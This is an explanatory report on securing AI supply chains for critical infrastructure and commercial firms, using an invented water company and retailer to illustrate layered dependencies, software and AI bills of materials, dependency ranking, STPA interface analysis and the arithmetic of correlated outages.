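# Securing the AI supply chain for critical national infrastructure and commercial products

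## What an AI supply chain is and who depends on it

An AI supply chain consists of all the components, services, organisations and people needed to build, deliver and run an AI system. It includes the factory that makes the chips, the company that rents out computing time, the workers who label training data, the volunteers who maintain free software packages, and the staff who connect the finished system to a control room or a shop. Most organisations make only a small part of this themselves and buy or download the rest, along with any faults in it.

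AI supply chain security matters especially for critical national infrastructure (CNI), the facilities and systems, such as power, water, health and transport, whose loss would seriously harm a country. Commercial products depend on much the same chips, cloud services and models, and infrastructure operators buy many of those products.

Where the AI supply chain starts and ends is partly a matter of choice. In *Supply chain*, a policy brief for the Atlantic Council (an American think tank), Brackett (2026) includes raw materials and manufacturing capacity, and warns policymakers against overly broad definitions. Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026) extends the chain to the end user. This longer version is more useful to a "deployer", an organisation that puts AI into use whether or not it built the system, because it includes the deployer's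 own data, staff and connections.

### The five layers

Plexal is a London innovation company and the Capacity Centre is a research group at Oxford University. The Laboratory for AI Security Research, a UK public-private initiative that began in 2024, supported their work. They sort the chain into five layers:

- Hardware is the physical equipment and its built-in software. One component is the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that does the many parallel calculations a model needs.
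- Compute infrastructure is what makes the hardware usable: storage, identity systems, the pipelines that build and release software. A virtual machine, which is a slice of a server that behaves like a separate computer, belongs here. An organisation can own this layer or rent it from a cloud provider.
- The AI core contains the data, the algorithm that sets how a model learns from it, and the model that results. The obvious component is the file of weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves.
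- Deployment covers moving a model from prototype into live use and looking after it there. A model registry, which records the available versions of a model, is a typical piece.
- Integration connects the system to its users and to other software. An example is the connector that passes a model's recommendation to a screen in a control room.

The five-layer scheme is workable, but it has no separate layer for software packages, which appear in nearly all five. New Zealand's NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, guidance issued jointly by cyber agencies from several governments, divides the same material differently and gives software and third-party services their own headings. Plexal and the Oxford centre address much of this problem with a list of "grey zones", where control is split or unclear. The five layers still work well as a starting point for asking who made each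 layer, who runs it and whether we can inspect it.

### Two invented organisations

A water company uses a forecasting model to recommend when its pumps should run. A contractor made the model by taking an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, and fine-tuning it (training it further) on the company's own records. An operator looks at each schedule before accepting it. A retailer has a shopping assistant on its website. The assistant sends customers' questions through an open-source gateway to a model that another company hosts. A gateway is software that routes requests to several AI models, and it often holds the access keys for all of them. The water company and the retailer rent computing from the same cloud region, a cluster of data centres in one area.

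| Layer | Water company | Retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Controls its sensors and pump controllers; cannot see the cloud provider's chips | Cannot see the chips that run the assistant or the model |
| Compute infrastructure | Rents the cloud region | Rents the same region; cannot see where the model's host runs it |
| AI core | Controls its pumping records and a copy of the weights; cannot see the data behind the original model | Controls its product catalogue; rents the model; cannot see weights or training data |
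| Deployment | Controls when a new version goes live, with the contractor's help | Controls the gateway, whose code it can read but did not write; cannot stop the host from changing the model |
| Integration | Controls the operator's screen and the approval step | Controls the chat window and its links to orders and customer accounts |

The water company is better placed in one respect. It has the weights, so it can freeze a version, test it and keep running it if the contractor goes out of business. But having the weights does not mean knowing what went into them. The contractor picked the original model from a very large public stock. The sharing site Hugging Face had over 2.5 million public models in February 2026, according to *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem*, a guest commentary by Melina Beykou for the London defence think tank RUSI.

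The retailer sees even less of the supply chain. A model delivered as a service hides several layers of it, which is much of why the model is easy to adopt. Even the list of companies involved can be incomplete. IAPP's *How shadow AI and hidden subprocessors are challenging governance and compliance efforts* quotes research by DataGrail, a privacy software company, in which a vendor might disclose one subprocessor (a further firm that handles the customer's data) while using two, three or four. DataGrail has a commercial interest in this problem, but the retailer has no easy way to check whether a vendor's list is complete.

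### Security and resilience

Security specialists define security as protecting three properties of a system from deliberate interference. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can read the information. A thief who copies the retailer's gateway logs, which contain customers' names and questions, breaches it. Integrity means that data and software are what they should be. If someone alters the pumping records before the contractor trains on them, the water company's model loses integrity, but it may go on producing schedules that look normal. Availability means that the system works when people need it. An attacker could make the retailer's assistant unavailable by flooding the gateway with requests.

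Resilience is the ability to keep an essential service going through a failure or attack and to recover afterwards. If a water company's forecasting model fails, for example, operators can return to a manual schedule they have practised and keep supplying water. An organisation can have security without resilience, or the reverse. It may defend a model well but have nothing to replace it if it fails. Failures can also happen without an attacker. New Zealand's NCSC includes low-quality training data among supply-chain risks, while noting that it is not an intentional attack.

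Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre would add explainability, fairness, robustness, reproducibility and accountability to the traditional security properties of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and regard them as equally important for AI. This is reasonable, since a model can be confidential, unaltered and available and still give bad advice. The drawback is that "security" comes to mean any desirable property of a system, and the people responsible for it lose track of the threats they are defending against.

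### The same weakness, different harm

As an illustration, suppose the shared cloud region fails for six hours and the water company has fourteen hours of treated water in its tanks. The retailer immediately loses its assistant and some sales. The water company's customers notice nothing, because the stored water outlasts the outage and operators can plan pumping themselves, as they did before the company used the model. They can do this only while someone on shift still remembers how to plan pumping without the model.

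If tampering makes both models give wrong answers without stopping them, the order of severity reverses. The retailer's assistant quotes discounts that do not exist, or gives one customer another's address. The retailer then faces refunds, legal claims and perhaps a regulator's investigation. These could ruin a small firm, but money can repair most of the harm. The water company's model understates evening demand and produces a faulty schedule. An operator who has seen hundreds of good schedules approves it, the tanks run low, and pressure drops across a district that may contain a hospital.

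Infrastructure failures that didn't involve AI show how large the harm can be. Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales, proposed a £22 million fine for South East Water after supply disruptions between 2020 and 2023 affected more than 286,000 people. Infrastructure companies therefore face the same kind of loss as the retailer, in addition to physical losses. Harm from infrastructure failures also spreads further, because other services depend on infrastructure. The ministerial statement in UK Parliament's *North Hyde Substation Outage Review* (2025) describes a fire at a single electricity substation that disrupted power to over 70,000 customers, including Heathrow Airport, which closed.

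Holding infrastructure to a high standard while leaving shopping assistants alone is difficult because the two buy from the same suppliers. An energy company could, for example, install the retailer's gateway for its own customer helpline. A weakness in a product for shops can therefore pass downstream (towards the users of components) to a power company without anyone intending it. Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026) summarises a February 2026 session that Britain's energy regulator held with the industry. Participants strongly emphasised resilience to cyber threats and adversarial inputs (inputs designed to mislead a model), particularly where energy firms might use off-the-shelf or public language models. Beykou points out that procurement rules for defence and parts of CNI already set basic cyber requirements, but only partly cover the managed services, third-party models and upstream data choices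 (those made closer to the makers of components) beneath an AI product.

### How far AI use has spread

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) estimates that about 35% of UK businesses with ten or more employees used at least one AI technology in June 2026, up from about 12% in September 2023. Among businesses with 250 or more employees, the figure was 49%. Only 10% of the adopters with ten or more employees said they used AI extensively. The most common ways of getting AI were free software and software or services bought from outside suppliers, so many firms rely on other organisations for almost all of their AI supply chain.

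Other surveys give very different numbers. The ONS cites a survey of senior executives that found 71% of UK firms using AI, and it attributes the gap largely to the question, because executives report any use anywhere in the firm. Its own survey of individuals found that 55% of employees use AI for work or education, some of them presumably without their employer's knowledge. ONS's *FOI reference* (2026) acknowledges that the business survey leaves out finance and insurance. The ONS still classes the business survey's results as statistics in development and advises caution.

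The invented retailer is ahead of most of its sector in adopting AI. Retail Week's *Wholesale and retail businesses slower to adopt AI than other sectors* (2026) cites an ONS figure of 15.7% for AI adoption in wholesale and retail. Data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe* reports that 34% of EU electricity and utilities companies used AI in 2025, compared with 20% of all enterprises and generally under 12% in transport and storage. The UK figure for transport and storage was 27.1% by May 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Transport & storage firms boost AI use by 11 points*), but that category includes parcels, haulage and warehousing, so it is a poor guide to railways or ports.

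The share of companies using AI does not show whether they use it to run physical equipment such as pumps and switches. For electricity networks, the best account is *Interim AI Adoption Plan* (Yu, 2026), a government-commissioned report based on about 80 survey submissions and more than 40 expert discussions. Yu found that AI is already used in grid operation, maintenance and planning, but that its application is "partial rather than systemic". Technology providers and researchers answered one of the two surveys, so the report is evidence that these uses exist, but not of how many operators have adopted them.

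The water sector is similar. Plimmer's *Water utilities jettison listening sticks and embrace AI* (2026) describes companies using AI to cut leaks, reduce sewage outflows and optimise energy use. The invented pump scheduler does something close to the last of these. United Utilities applies AI to data from more than 25,000 sewer sensors. A regulator's announcement in WiredGov, *Water companies face new obligations to prove their infrastructure is fit for purpose*, credits this with helping to prevent over 8,000 blockages in five years, though that count depends on a guess about how many would have happened otherwise. Ofwat published its first AI adoption plan on 12 June 2026. According to Kurrant's *Ofwat Backs AI For The Water Sector As Data Centre Demand Strains Supply* (2026), the plan encourages wider use in leakage detection, network management, billing and regulatory reporting. *Adoption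 of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations* (2023) randomly sampled 49 large US water utilities and found that 12 had used AI in any form, mostly as experiments or partial models.

### How much adopters know about their suppliers

Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre report results from a multiple-choice survey that 18 people from 13 organisations completed before a workshop in September 2025. Of these respondents, 78% said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain, and 28% said it had changed vendors because of trust or compliance problems.

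With 18 respondents, 78% is 14 people and 28% is five. Even a random sample of that size would have 95% margins of roughly 55% to 91% for visibility and 12% to 51% for changing vendors. These respondents were people connected with a workshop on AI supply-chain security, so they were not randomly chosen and were probably more alert to the problem than most. The organisations named include security vendors (Cisco, Fortinet) and the Oxford centre itself, but no water, energy or health operator. Some organisations supplied more than one answer. The survey is reasonable evidence that people who work on this professionally often cannot see their whole chain, but it doesn't support an estimate for businesses in general, still less for infrastructure.

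A larger survey had similar results. IBM's Institute for Business Value surveyed 1,000 senior executives around the world in 2026, and a majority did not fully understand their dependencies across AI vendors, models and infrastructure, according to TechFinitive's *Organisations struggle with AI sovereignty, IBM finds*. About 71% said that switching their main AI vendor or model would be difficult, so the five respondents who had changed vendors are notable despite their small number. IBM sells AI systems and advice about them, so it has a commercial interest in these findings.

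Part of the problem predates AI. Achilles, which sells supply-chain risk management, surveyed 2,805 organisations in sectors including energy and transport about their suppliers of every kind. According to Cargo Insights, only 6% reported full visibility of their suppliers' suppliers and the tier beyond.

Backslash Security's *2026 SANS AI Survey* (2026) summarises a survey by the security training organisation SANS, in which 69% of respondents' organisations assessed the AI risks of third parties, yet 47% trusted vendors to manage their own AI risk without an audit. Leaders were more likely than practitioners to say that their organisation had a formal AI risk programme (50% compared with 36%), although both groups answered a question with identical wording.

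## Listing the components and ranking the dependencies

An organisation that cannot see its whole AI supply chain can start by listing the parts it knows about. The list is more useful if the organisation starts with the essential service and works back to the software. A water company that starts with its installed software will find the forecasting model, but it may miss the contractor who knows how to retrain the model, or the one operator who can still plan pumping by hand.

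### From the service back to its parts

The procedure has five steps:

1. Name the service and how long customers can do without it. "Adequate water pressure in every district" is a service. "The forecasting model" isn't.
2. Trace what the service needs. Pressure needs full tanks, and full tanks need a pump schedule. The schedule comes from an operator planning by hand or from the model, which needs its weights, recent pumping records and the cloud region.
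3. Record each component, its version, its maker and the firm that supplied it, which is often a different firm.
4. Write "unknown" where nobody can find the answer. A blank could just mean that nobody asked.
5. Update the record whenever a component changes, and put a named person in charge of doing so.

Software tools can do much of the third step. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a structured inventory of the components in a piece of software and the relationships between them. It is nested because components have components of their own. Programs can read both of the two common formats, SPDX (System Package Data Exchange) and CycloneDX, so a scanner can look up each component in a database of known vulnerabilities.

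### What changed for ordinary software in 2026

In 2021 the NTIA, a US government agency, published the first widely used baseline for SBOMs, which listed seven data fields and some working practices. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) replaced it in July 2026 and creates no new legal requirements. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote the new document with 17 other bodies from the US and abroad.

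The update adds ten fields. Seven describe the SBOM itself, including the tool that made it and the author's digital signature. The other three give a component's licence, its hash and the algorithm used to calculate the hash. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different string.

Two changes to the old rules probably matter more than the new fields. The 2021 version covered only top-level dependencies, the packages a developer chose directly. The new version also covers transitive dependencies, which are the packages those packages need, and so on down the chain. SBOM authors should also now distinguish between information they don't have and information they are withholding. Each new version of the software should come with a new SBOM.

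CISA sets a demanding standard for completeness. If someone reports a vulnerability in an unlisted component, the recipient should be able to conclude that the software is unaffected.

### What the G7 agencies add for AI

An SBOM for AI, also called an AIBOM, extends the software inventory to models, data and infrastructure. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, which brings together the G7 countries' cyber agencies, published 50 minimum elements for one, grouped into seven clusters.

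| Cluster | Elements | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The inventory itself: its author, date, tool and version, and which components include or derive from others |
| System | 9 | The whole AI system: its parts, its producer, its purpose, and how data moves between the parts and to outside services |
| Models | 13 | Each model's version, producer, hash, licence, training methods, limitations and lineage (the model it descends from) |
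| Datasets | 10 | Each dataset's content, source, sensitivity and licence, and how its makers collected, cleaned and labelled it |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software needed to run the system, and a link to a hardware inventory if there is one |
| Security properties | 4 | Security controls, certifications, the producer's security policy and a link to known vulnerabilities |
| Performance indicators | 2 | Results of security tests, and operating figures such as uptime |

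The elements are voluntary. They add to the ordinary SBOM, which is still needed because an AI system is also software. ANSSI, the French cyber agency, warns in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) that the list will probably change as the technology does. The law firm Morgan Lewis suggests in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) that the elements may become a practical expectation anyway, through contracts, procurement rules and insurance questionnaires.

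Large companies already collect much of this information. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes a trial at a multinational software firm, where a team spent four months of 2024 comparing a proposed AIBOM specification with the firm's own paperwork. The specification covered everything on the internal checklists for developers and 60% of the fields in existing model cards, the documents in which publishers describe their models. The trial involved only one firm, and the specification was not the G7's.

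The G7 list has two gaps that affect both invented organisations. The hardware element only links to an existing inventory, which a customer of a large cloud provider is unlikely to have. The list also has no element for what an AI system may do without human approval. The working group recognised that this would help people judge the damage from a compromise, but left it out, noting that jurisdictions may deal with it differently. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) similarly points out that an ordinary SBOM lists software components but not the authority held by an agent, an AI system that takes actions through software tools. Deployers will have to add these permissions to the list themselves.

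### A short inventory for the water company

Every entry in this inventory of the forecasting model is illustrative.

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Pump schedule forecaster, version 3.2. Recommends schedules; cannot operate pumps |
| Service it supports | Water pressure in all districts. Operators can plan by hand; last practice in March |
| Lineage | The contractor's fine-tuned version of an open-weight forecasting model, version 1.4 |
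| Hash of the original weights | 7c1e…40bd (SHA-256). Matches the publisher's value |
| Hash of the fine-tuned weights | e92a…17f6 (SHA-256). Our own calculation on delivery |
| Fine-tuning data | Our pumping records, 2019 to 2025, from the control-room archive |
| Training data of the original model | **Unknown.** The publisher names no datasets. The contractor asked on 12 February and got no reply |
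| Software packages | 143, in a separate CycloneDX file |
| Hardware | **Unknown.** The cloud provider does not disclose it |
| Data flow | Pumping records go to the cloud region; schedules come back to the operator's screen |
| Who can change it | The contractor's update account can replace the weights |

The company can use the hashes to check that the model running today is the one it received. They do not show that the file was safe when it arrived. Nor do they prove that the contractor really started from the model named under lineage, so that entry rests on the contractor's word. (Signing a model, a separate check, shows who vouches for the file.)

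The training-data row reads "unknown", and the reason and date beside it make that entry useful. "Public demand data" would be a guess, which a later reader might take for a fact and not ask again. The hardware row also reads "unknown", although the cloud provider is withholding the information, because CISA's distinction between unknown and withheld information applies to whoever writes the inventory. The water company writes this one and has no hardware information to withhold.

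### Ranking what is on the list

Inventories get long. Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compliance*, counted an average of 1,143 dependencies per project in popular JavaScript projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Nobody can check that many with equal care, so the deployer needs an order. One simple method scores each component from 1 to 3 on four questions:

- **Speed:** how soon does harm follow if we lose it? (1 = after a week or more, 2 = within days, 3 = within an hour or so)
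- **Replacement:** how long would a working substitute take? (1 = a day, 2 = up to a month, 3 = longer)
- **Access:** what can it reach? (1 = nothing sensitive, 2 = customer or operating data, 3 = access keys, or the power to change other systems)
- **Sharing:** how many of our services use it? (1 = one, 2 = two or three, 3 = four or more)

The next table applies the method to the retailer, again with illustrative scores. Suppose four of its services now call AI models through the gateway, and it has already tested a second model supplier.

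| Component | Speed | Replacement | Access | Sharing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud region | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Open-source gateway | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Hosted model from a famous supplier | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Link to orders and customer accounts | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Logging package | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Product catalogue | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 |

The gateway ranks above the model supplier, even though it is free and most of the retailer's managers have probably never heard of it. If the supplier fails, the gateway can send questions to the second supplier, but a gateway failure stops all four services even when every model is working. Someone who breaks into the gateway also gets the keys to every model account. Without a second supplier, the hosted model's replacement score would rise to 3 and its total to 10, still one point below the gateway's total.

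The totals rank consequences only roughly and ignore how likely each failure is. A component with 12 points is not one and a half times as critical as one with 8. Adding the scores can also hide a problem, as with the retailer's logging package, which it would hardly notice losing but which could, if tampered with, read everything that passes through it. It therefore makes sense to check every component with an access score of 3 first, whatever its total. Assessing what happens when several components fail together needs a different calculation.

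The same component can also rank differently in two organisations. The cloud region scores 3 for speed at the retailer but 2 at the water company, because the water company's tanks hold fourteen hours of treated water.

Firms seem to rank their components before they have finished listing them. Williams and Migues (2025), in *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption*, interviewed 61 practitioners at nine security-focused software organisations and scored their progress on 73 tasks from 0 (not started) to 1 (done). The average score was 0.58 for analysing which components are critical and 0.42 for keeping an inventory of assets. A firm that ranks components from memory will probably leave out small ones, such as a gateway.

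### Do inventories improve security?

CISA argues that organisations with SBOMs respond to new vulnerabilities much faster, because they can search a list to see whether they are affected. This is plausible, but CISA cites no measurement for it, and none of the studies below compares break-ins or response times with and without an inventory. They measure whether inventories are complete and correct, and whether anyone uses them.

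AIBOMs for public models are far from complete. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used an open-source tool to generate AIBOMs for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, each with more than 100 downloads. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, and the highest was under 69. All had the required structural fields, such as a serial number, but only 39% named any dataset, 17% described technical limitations, and 0.22% had a description that was more than a placeholder. The water company's "unknown" for training data is therefore typical.

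The tool may have caused some of these gaps. Several fields, including intended use, were empty in all 97,940 files, more likely because the tool failed to extract the information than because no publisher wrote it. Better tools could fix that, though they can't recover what a publisher never wrote down. *AIGen* (2026) automates AIBOMs from developers' own records, and in a test on eight projects it was accurate for structured fields and weaker on free text. A contractor choosing between models could favour the better-documented ones, and whether a model cites a research paper is a useful sign. Erfan and colleagues found that 65% of models that cited a paper also named a dataset, compared with 35% of the rest.

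Ordinary SBOMs have had longer to mature, but many are still wrong. Bhuiyan and colleagues examined SBOMs for 10,000 GitHub projects, and none of those from GitHub's own tool met the 2021 minimum, because all of them lacked supplier names. The team then tested four tools against the true dependencies of 600 projects. For Python, the main language of machine learning, the tools found on average between 32% and 66% of the packages, and gave the right version for between 22% and 70% of those they found. Microsoft's tool found 98% of packages in Java projects, so the choice of tool matters a lot. But at the Python rates, a package's absence from an SBOM is weak evidence that the software doesn't contain it, and CISA's standard depends on that inference.

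*A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou, 2025) attributes inaccurate and inconsistent SBOMs more to the input than to the tools. Many tests give the tool a project file, which lists only direct dependencies and often a range of acceptable versions. A lock file records the exact version of every package installed, including transitive dependencies. In the paper's test of 2,414 projects, tools produced accurate and consistent SBOMs from lock files. I think generating SBOMs from lock files is good advice but not a complete answer.

 

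Zhou and colleagues took their correct answers from the lock files, so their test mainly shows that the tools read those files properly. Every JavaScript project in the Bhuiyan comparison had a lock file, yet two popular tools, Trivy and Syft, found only 27% and 40% of the packages. Differences in how the two teams ran the tools may explain the conflicting results.

An accurate list of components can still lead to false alerts. In the cases that Zhou and colleagues checked by hand, 92% of the scanners' alerts were false, mainly because the program never called the vulnerable code. Tracing which functions the program calls removed 62% of the false alerts. If tracing removed no real alerts, 100 alerts would fall to about 43, of which 8 would be real. *A Practical Solution to Systematically Monitor Inconsistencies in SBOM-based Vulnerability Scanners* (2025) tested scanners on 16 realistic SBOMs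 and found that they may also skip some of the listed components without warning, so the user may see a clean report and have no reason to doubt it.

There is less vulnerability information to look up for models and datasets. *AI Supply Chain*, from GCSCC, the Oxford centre behind the five-layer scheme, reports early findings from interviews with people who run the main bill-of-materials initiatives. It identifies the lack of a global repository of AI vulnerabilities as a main challenge and calls bills of materials "necessary but not sufficient". The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group agrees that an SBOM for AI does little until someone connects it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories.

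### Three practical objections

Hosted models are the hardest to list, because the host can change them without notice. CISA accepts that SBOMs are an awkward fit for online services, and that a new SBOM for every change could overwhelm both suppliers and customers. It suggests that suppliers could provide automated snapshots instead. Until its host provides them, the retailer can record the model's name and version label, enter the hash as "unknown", and run the same test questions every day. If the answers shift suddenly, the retailer won't know what changed, but it can ask the host.

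Suppliers also withhold information, even from powerful customers. Hamer, Morrison and colleagues (2026), in *S3C2 Summit 2025-07*, report on a meeting of 12 people from six US government agencies. Participants described vendors who said they could not provide an SBOM, sent part of one, or admitted to using open-source software without saying which. One participant had found it effective to use the agency's size as leverage, but a regional water company doesn't have that option. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) adds that producers can plausibly blame their tools for missing components. CISA says that recipients may consider an SBOM incomplete if the author withholds essential data. Unless the law requires an SBOM, a deployer with a choice of suppliers may do best to count a refusal or missing data against the product.

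The objection that nobody reads the lists has the most support. Williams and Migues interviewed nine organisations that took supply-chain security seriously, and the average score for using SBOMs from suppliers was 0.03 out of 1. Scores went up in steps of 0.25, so one organisation had begun to try it and the other eight had not started. However, the interviews date from 2022 and 2023, and *Software Dark Matter* cites surveys suggesting that use has become more common since. One participant at a meeting described by Hamer and colleagues had found SBOMs a big help with new releases, because staff could check which components had changed instead of doing a full analysis.

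A deployer can test its inventory with a simple drill. Twice a year, the water company could pick a package at random, pretend someone has just reported a serious flaw in it, and time how long staff take to find every affected system and the person who can update it. If staff give up on the inventory and phone the contractor, the company knows which entries to fix.

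## Working out how failures combine and cross interfaces

An inventory lists the parts of an AI system, and a ranking shows which single loss would do the most damage. But several parts can fail at once because they depend on the same thing. The system can also fail while every part works as its maker specified, because one part relies on a false assumption about another.

### Accidents in which no component fails

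NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander this way. Sensors in the landing legs were meant to signal touchdown so that the software could shut down the descent engines. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains that the legs also produced false signals as they unfolded. This was normal, but nobody had put it in the software's requirements, so the software shut down the engines while the lander was still 40 metres up.

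The handbook has a more everyday example from the ferries of Washington state. A car rental company had installed an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the devices disabled the rental cars, which blocked the ferries until tow trucks arrived.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a theory of accidents that covers such cases. It treats safety as a problem of control, in which a system is safe as long as something keeps its parts and their interactions within safe limits. The traditional method is to take a system apart, estimate how often each part fails and combine the estimates. According to Leveson and Thomas, this works only if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as they do together, and have no feedback loops between them. Older electromechanical equipment came close enough to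 meeting these conditions, but AI systems often don't. For instance, the water company's forecasting model is in a feedback loop because its schedules affect the pumping records that the contractor will use to train the next version.

### STPA applied to one interface

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is built on this theory. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists four steps: define the purpose of the analysis, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and identify loss scenarios. These steps work well on an interface, a point where one component or organisation passes data, code, authority or responsibility to another. The example here is the screen where the water company's operator approves the model's schedule, and all its details are illustrative.

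Defining the purpose means naming the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. VTT, a Finnish research centre, describes a hazard as a state that comes before a loss and that designers can eliminate or control. The loss here is inadequate water pressure in a district. The hazard is a tank with too little water for the coming demand, so the company prohibits any schedule that would take a tank below four hours' supply.

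The control structure is a map of commands and feedback. When the operator approves a schedule, it goes to the pump controllers, which run the pumps. Sensors report tank levels to the operator and to the control-room archive. The archive feeds the model, which sends its next schedule to the operator's screen. The map also includes what the operator believes about the tanks and the forecast, because people act on their beliefs. *STPA intro* (Thomas, 2020) analyses an air accident in which the pilot raised the nose at low speed, believing that thrust was increasing or would increase to match.

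STPA then asks how each command could be unsafe. There are four possibilities, and each applies to the operator's approval:

| How the approval can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The operator doesn't give it | The old schedule runs out and the pumps stay off overnight |
| The operator gives it when it causes harm | The schedule underestimates evening demand |
| It comes at the wrong time | At 5 pm, the operator approves a schedule based on tank levels from 6 am |
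| It stays in force too long | A main bursts, but the pumps follow the morning's schedule until midnight |

The last step is to work out why any of these would happen. Suppose the company upgrades its archive in January. The new software records local time, but the model is built to use Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). The two are identical in a British winter, so every test passes. After the clocks go forward in March, the archive records a 7 pm peak in demand as 19:00, the model treats that as 19:00 UTC, and the screen correctly converts the forecast to 8 pm local time. The pumps then fill the tanks an hour late every evening. Usually the stored water covers the gap, but on the first hot evening of the year a small tank at the edge of the network runs low. The archive, the model and the screen have all met their specifications, and the operator had no obvious reason to reject the schedule.

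This scenario leads to testable requirements. The archive must give a time zone with every record. The screen should show yesterday's forecast beside yesterday's actual demand, so an operator can notice a peak that keeps arriving early. A simple calculation outside the model should block any schedule that breaks the four-hour limit. It would also catch many bad schedules with other causes, including tampering, provided it doesn't rely on the model's own demand forecast.

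Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found, and more, at much lower cost. They are the method's leading advocates, and for details they refer readers to workshops devoted to it. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) also describes the method as valuable, but identifies cost as the main constraint on its use. It applied STPA to an AI tool for safety analysis and found hazards such as an unlogged model call and a report issued with unresolved validation errors. A small utility probably can't analyse every interface this way, but it could start with those where a wrong message can affect physical equipment.

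### What one side wrongly assumes of the other

Most interface problems involve one side making a false assumption about the other, and six kinds of assumption cover most cases. The table below pairs them with the eleven "grey zones" of unclear control that Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre identify. The pairing is a rough judgement, and several zones would fit in more than one row.

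| Mismatch | The false assumption | Grey zones |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Someone upstream has checked this | Open-source dependencies; pre-trained models and on-device inference; federated AI, in which many devices train a model on data they keep |
| Permissions | The other side can do only what its job requires | Agent ecosystems |
| Data meaning | A value or label means the same to both sides | Data and annotation services; synthetic data |
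| Timing | This information is current | Edge computing and end-of-life devices |
| Version | This is the same thing we tested | Model-as-a-service; DevOps tooling, which builds and releases software |
| Responsibility | The other side is watching for trouble | Collaboration between organisations; shadow IT, meaning tools that staff use unofficially |

The archive's time zone caused a mismatch in what the data meant. Timing problems are common in edge computing, which runs software on or near the equipment it serves. Plexal and the Oxford centre note that edge devices often lack patches and live monitoring because they have little storage and power. Suppose an old sensor at a remote tank resends its last reading whenever the radio link drops, because its designers thought an old reading was better than none. The model treats every reading as new, so a tank that is emptying looks steady until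 the link returns. If the sensor stamped each reading with the time it was taken, the model could reject the old ones.

Model-as-a-service can cause a version mismatch. The retailer's gateway switches to a second supplier whenever the first is slow, but the retailer wrote and tested its instructions on the first supplier's model. The second model applies the discount limit less strictly. Leveson and Thomas describe a far more dangerous substitution. In a planned test, a Navy pilot fired what should have been a dummy missile at the aircraft in front. An antenna was in the way, so the software selected a missile in a better position, which was live. The retailer should test its instructions on both models and record which one gave each answer.

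When organisations share a model without managing its risks together, some risks tend to become nobody's responsibility. The water company assumes that its contractor monitors security notices for the 143 software packages behind the forecaster, but the contract only requires the contractor to fix faults the company reports. When a notice is issued for one of the packages, nobody acts on it, and neither side has broken the contract.

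### The arithmetic of outages and compromises

STPA finds ways a system can fail but doesn't estimate how often those failures will happen. Simple arithmetic helps estimate this for ordinary outages. The rates in these examples are illustrative.

Suppose the retailer's assistant needs six services at once: the cloud region, a login service, the gateway, the hosted model, the product catalogue and the link to customer orders. Each works 99.9% of the time, so each is down for about 9 hours a year. If their outages are independent, all six work at the same time 0.999⁶ = 99.4% of the time, so the assistant is down for about 52 hours a year.

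A backup supplier reduces downtime, but by much less if both suppliers share a dependency. If two model suppliers are each unavailable 1% of the time, and their outages are independent, both are down 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. Now suppose that a tenth of each supplier's outages have a cause that stops both, such as the failure of a cloud region they share. This is a common-cause failure, in which several components fail at once because they share a dependency. The shared cause alone stops both suppliers 0.1% of the time. Independent outages that happen to overlap add 0.9% × 0.9%, or about 0.008%, for a total of about 0.11%, or more than nine hours a year. Over 90% of this comes from the shared cause, so reducing each supplier's other outages would hardly help.

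A more general formula uses the correlation between two failures. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, apply it to wrong answers, but it works for outages too. If the two failure rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation is ρ, then:

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

With both rates at 1%, a correlation of just 0.1 gives 0.109%, almost eleven times the figure for independent failures.

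The calculation for tampering resembles the one for six services. If an AI system has 200 dependencies, each with a 0.1% chance of compromise in a year, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. With 1,143 dependencies, the average that Bhuiyan and colleagues counted in popular JavaScript projects, the chance would be about 68%. Real rates surely differ a lot between packages, so these results show how risk grows with the number of dependencies and are not forecasts.

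The figures of 52 hours, 0.01% and 18% all assume that failures are independent, meaning that one failure makes another no more or less likely. Shared hosting, copied code, a common maintainer or an update that reaches everything on the same day can break this assumption. Attackers can also break it because they favour components that many organisations use, as those who compromised the LiteLLM gateway did.

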